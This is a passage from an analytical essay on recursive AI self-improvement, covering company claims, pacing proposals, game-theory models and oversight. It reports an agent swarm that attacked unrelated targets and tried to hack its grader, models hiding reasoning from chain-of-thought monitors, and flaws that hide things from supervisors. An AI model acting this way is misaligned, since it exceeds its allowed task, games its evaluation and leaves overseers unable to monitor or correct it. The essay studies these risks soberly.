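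The question about the "self" is a weaker objection to the five premises. Good's machines design successors, so his reasoning doesn't need a self that persists from one generation to the next. Renaming the process "AI improving AI" would leave every premise unchanged. Marcus's demand for new ideas does challenge the first premise, but he only expresses more confidence and adds no new argument to the dispute about research judgement.

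Companies buy the chips, choose the goals and start the training runs, but the term "self-improvement" suggests something that happens inside a machine. As long as companies make those decisions, they can also stop the runs. If AI took over the decisions, the term would be more accurate.

Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June account as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. When Salvaggio wrote, days before the shares began trading, the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Willison described recursive self-improvement as OpenAI's "new AGI". The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intelligence" was itself a marketing term when John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a 1955 grant proposal. Their list of research tasks already included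 "self-improvement" by machines.

A company that profits from a claim may still be right about it. Its motive is a reason to discount its own measurements and give more weight to people with less to gain, but those people disagree. METR found a real acceleration, while Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents they tested couldn't do open-ended research. Marketing also explains only part of what Anthropic published, since the same account said it would be good for the world to be able to slow AI development. Marcus, who saw no cause for panic, thought that argument deserved consideration.

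## Whether companies should pursue the broad version

People who doubt that automated AI research will lead to superintelligence can still ask whether a company should pursue the broad version. Its supporters need to show what the extra speed and autonomy would add, because AI that speeds up research while people choose the direction would also be useful.

### What the extra speed would bring

OpenAI argues that automated research can make advanced intelligence cheaper, so that people everywhere benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died only a few years before a cure for his disease arrived, which illustrates that people also die when progress is delayed.

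But these benefits come from capable AI, however it is developed. A model can help find a drug without having designed itself. If companies would reach the same abilities anyway, the broad loop only brings the benefits some years sooner. That matters enormously to people who are ill now, but a loss of control over AI could be permanent.

Automated safety research is a better argument for the broad version. If AI's abilities rise quickly, safety research at human speed may not keep up. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. Pachocki adds that safety and capability have been hard to separate in practice. For example, companies couldn't read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions until they had built models that reason in writing.

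Conitzer welcomes help from AI but says that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". People would still have to build the AI that takes over the research, and that AI would be aligned only if they had done this last piece of work well. He calls relying on full automation a "Hail Mary". His argument is convincing against handing everything over at once but weaker against a gradual handover in which people check each step while they still can. The gradual handover, however, is closer to the narrow version.

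Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they are needed for defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. He also warns against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness". Defenders need to stay ahead of attackers, but this requires speed only while attackers keep getting better models.

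A similar argument is that a less careful rival might get ahead. Anthropic also used this argument to defend dropping its promise to pause, and Amodei is particularly worried about authoritarian states. It is a good reason not to stop alone when a less careful rival is close behind. But a company that races to stay ahead has less time to be careful, so the argument supports going only as fast as the rival makes necessary.

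### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Anthropic's worry that misbehaviour could worsen with each generation depends on whether models repair the flaws they inherit. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw, which every later model inherits. Over 49 generations, the number in the earlier example of a hundredfold increase in capability, the chance of avoiding such a flaw is

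$0.98^{49} \approx 0.37$

If each generation instead had an even chance of fixing a flaw it inherited, the chance that a given model had one would settle at about 4% (0.02 / 0.52). The most worrying flaws are therefore those that make a model less likely to repair them, such as a habit of hiding things from its supervisors.

An AI might want, for its own sake, to prevent its successors' goals from drifting. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, describes the problem an AI must solve to build a more capable successor that is aligned to it. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* describes a "hard" form of self-improvement in which an AI keeps its goals, so the problem doesn't arise. But an AI that trains a new model from scratch has to align its successor, just as people have to align the AI, and each generation could drift further from the original goals.

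The contrast is too sharp, because an AI that edits itself isn't guaranteed to keep its goals. If it doesn't understand the learned connections it consists of, it could change its goals by accident. The Gödel machine's proofs would prevent this, but nobody knows how to write such proofs for a frontier model. Knowing how its network stores its goals would let an AI protect them, and might also let it pass them on to a new model.

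People should want an AI to solve the successor alignment problem, and so preserve its goals, only if those goals are good. If they are bad, people should hope it fails, though a successor with different goals might be no better. Training a new model at least gives people a chance to test it before they use it, whereas an AI that edits itself while running may not give them that chance.

An AI's own caution might stop the loop. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reasons as people to fear a more capable system, and would probably avoid creating one. The paper allows that some AIs might not recognise the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve safely.

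This would be a weak safeguard even if the argument is right about most AIs. If 99 agents out of 100 refuse to build a successor, the remaining one can still build it. Companies also choose which models do their research, and they are unlikely to choose ones that refuse. Current models show little such reluctance. For instance, OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug the model's own training run.

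*Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* tentatively concludes that improving a model's training data is riskier than improving its training algorithms, because models get most of their behaviour from data. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine, for example, probably had no effect on Gemini's values, but an AI that writes its successor's training texts could pass on its own values without anyone intending it. If Ho is right that much recent software progress came from better data, including data that models produce, the riskier kind of improvement is already common.

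### Oversight and power

People can correct a flawed model only if they notice the flaw. OpenAI looks for flaws mainly by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is getting less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

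Amodei's main example of failed oversight is the Hugging Face break-in. He describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. His worry is a guess about future abilities, but the incident shows that a company's agents can take serious actions that it hasn't authorised and doesn't notice in time.

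Even a well-aligned AI could concentrate power. Pachocki expects a few people with a large computer will be able to do what once took thousands of experts. If the best models also stay inside the companies that make them, outsiders will lack both the same abilities and a clear view of how fast AI is advancing.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about these risks in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable systems for internal use.

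The second figure leaves out some disagreement. Of the 20 participants who clearly said what companies would do with models capable of AI research, 10 expected them to stay in-house, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. A company might keep such a model because it may be worth more as a researcher than as a product. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But companies also need revenue and investors, which pushes them to release their models.

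In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 18 of the participants thought self-improvement would make other dangers worse or leave less time to deal with them, and six expected a winner-take-all outcome. But 16 also expressed doubts at some point that improvements would compound. Many participants therefore took the risk seriously without being sure that the broad loop would work.

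The interviews are better evidence of why researchers worry than of how many do. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews were also about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which today's models arguably do. Some of the 20 who saw a severe risk may therefore not have had the broad version in mind.

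Anthropic's restrictions on outside users show how an advantage in AI research could become concentrated. According to company documentation that Willison quotes, Anthropic limits how well Claude helps users develop frontier models, including building the systems that train them. Willison also quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who objected that if a company has the best model and wants a slowdown, it should make sure its own staff can't use the model either.

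### The companies' reservations

The companies share some of these doubts. In the announcement that reported its research intern, OpenAI said that the benefits of automated research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It said the decision must depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices, but didn't say who would make those choices or how.

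Pachocki goes further in his essay. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which governments or outside auditors could then enforce. OpenAI had already slowed down once, when it paused training after the Hugging Face breach.

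Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*.

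Amodei's plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first part. In June it had said that a meaningful pause would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes.

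Anthropic says it expects it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It admits that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that countries took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms treaties. Requiring a verifiable pause by other developers is reasonable, but it is so demanding that a company could support a pause in principle for years and never have to begin one.

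Pachocki doubts that researchers should collectively try to greatly accelerate AI research, yet OpenAI is pursuing this to stay at the frontier. Companies may therefore each follow their own interests and all end up worse off.

### Two parties with a button

People often call such a situation a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer tests this with a simple game in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1, but each start also causes expected damage $r$ to both parties.

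If the risks add up, two starts cause damage of $2r$. If the parties share a single risk, because self-improving AI either ends in disaster or doesn't no matter who builds it, two starts are no more dangerous than one. The table gives one party's result in Conitzer's four examples.

| Risks | $r$ | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start and are better off |
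| Add up | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start and are worse off |
| Add up | 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |
| Shared | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Each does what it expects the other to do |

When the risks add together, starting changes a party's own result by $1 - r$, whatever the other does. Both parties start if $r$ is below 1, but they gain from this only if $r$ is below 1/2, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma only when $r$ is between 1/2 and 1. Many people at the event Conitzer attended thought $r$ was well above 1. If they are right, starting is a mistake even for a party that cares only about itself.

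The last row represents the argument that "they will do it anyway". If the other party starts, the danger exists regardless, and holding back only means missing the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one does, the other might as well enjoy some too. He suggests that the tenants could reach this absurd position gradually, if they had always lit tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only large ones. Companies used to racing each other with narrow self-improvement could gradually move to the broad version in the same way.

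The game also shows how much trust holding back requires. In the last row, a party that starts loses 1/2 whatever the other does, while one that holds back loses 3/2 if the other starts and nothing otherwise. Holding back is therefore better if the chance of the other starting is below one third. If $r$ were 3, the threshold would be two thirds. So the more dangerous both parties think self-improvement is, the less certain each needs to be that the other will hold back.

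The parties may disagree about the danger. If one thinks $r$ is 1/4, it starts, and if the risk is shared, the other then does best to start as well, even if it thinks $r$ is 3/2. Persuading a rival that the danger is real may therefore do as much good as a system of inspections. The model also assumes that a careful company's AI is as dangerous as a careless one's, so it can't show whether a careful company should try to build its AI first to defend everyone else.

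### Protest and proposed limits

Some of the strongest protests have come from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it.

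Outside critics want more than a slower pace. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous AI research "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" (Fortune, *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026).

In November, Amodei turned his plan into principles for US legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and wider measures to pace frontier AI development. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

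Anthropic also set itself a small speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. The rule partly answers Howard's objection, since Anthropic's staff can't use their best model for this work during the wait either.

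Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's offer hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. After reading the second essay, he thought that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

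The actual delay would probably be shorter still, because the previous model can keep working. If a new model makes research 20% faster, two weeks without it delay the company's progress by little more than two days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is a week. But the rule becomes stricter as the loop speeds up, since a company that trained a new frontier model every month would spend almost half its time waiting. The rule is useful as an experiment, but a 14-day wait would hardly slow an intelligence explosion.

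### Can a rule separate the two versions?

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* identifies the main question in the debate about pacing as whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. A complete ban would stop both versions, along with the safety research and cheaper models that the narrow one can bring. A selective rule is hard to write because the same agents doing the same work could belong to either version, depending on whether their improvements keep producing further ones.

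One option is to limit how far companies remove people from AI development. Field and colleagues quote an international statement that no AI should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This rule would permit the narrow version and forbid a lab with no people in it. But human reviewers might approve every proposal. Conitzer asks whether a judge who sees that a program has labelled a defendant "high-risk" will ever overrule it, and AI research would be much harder to judge than a bail application. Evaluators inside the company could at least check whether reviewers understand the proposals and whether they ever reject one.

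Another option is to limit speed. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it could safely advance and commit to going no faster, unless it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A legal limit wouldn't need that exception for competitors bound by the same law.

Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and a law caps growth at 81-fold a year. AI could then double the pace of progress, but a self-sustaining loop could not accelerate beyond that. The cap would prevent an explosion but might not prevent superintelligence. If superintelligence required a million times today's effective compute (an invented figure), it would take just over three years at the capped pace and just over six at the old one. To stop the broad version altogether, the law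 would also have to bar companies from passing a set level of capability without strong evidence of safety.

Such limits depend on accurate measurements. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so a regulator couldn't use it to tell whether the company was obeying a limit of 2. Companies can also shift work to whatever a rule doesn't cover, as OpenAI's researchers did when they responded to restrictions on Astra by using the chips for other models. Field adds that a precise threshold is easier to enforce but less suited to an uncertain danger. The people he interviewed disagreed about red lines, though nearly all favoured more transparency.

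A rule that combines pace and human review could still roughly separate the two versions. Companies could use AI freely for research that people direct, but they would need permission for growth above a set pace or for a research process that runs without meaningful human review. Mistakes near the boundary would be inevitable, since a strict limit would block some harmless progress and a loose one would let a slow broad loop continue.

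AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that regulating domestically first may be good, although the group has also proposed an international effort. A US law could change Conitzer's game for American companies, because each would know that its domestic rivals faced the same penalty for starting. Companies in other countries would still be free to start unless their governments agreed to similar limits.
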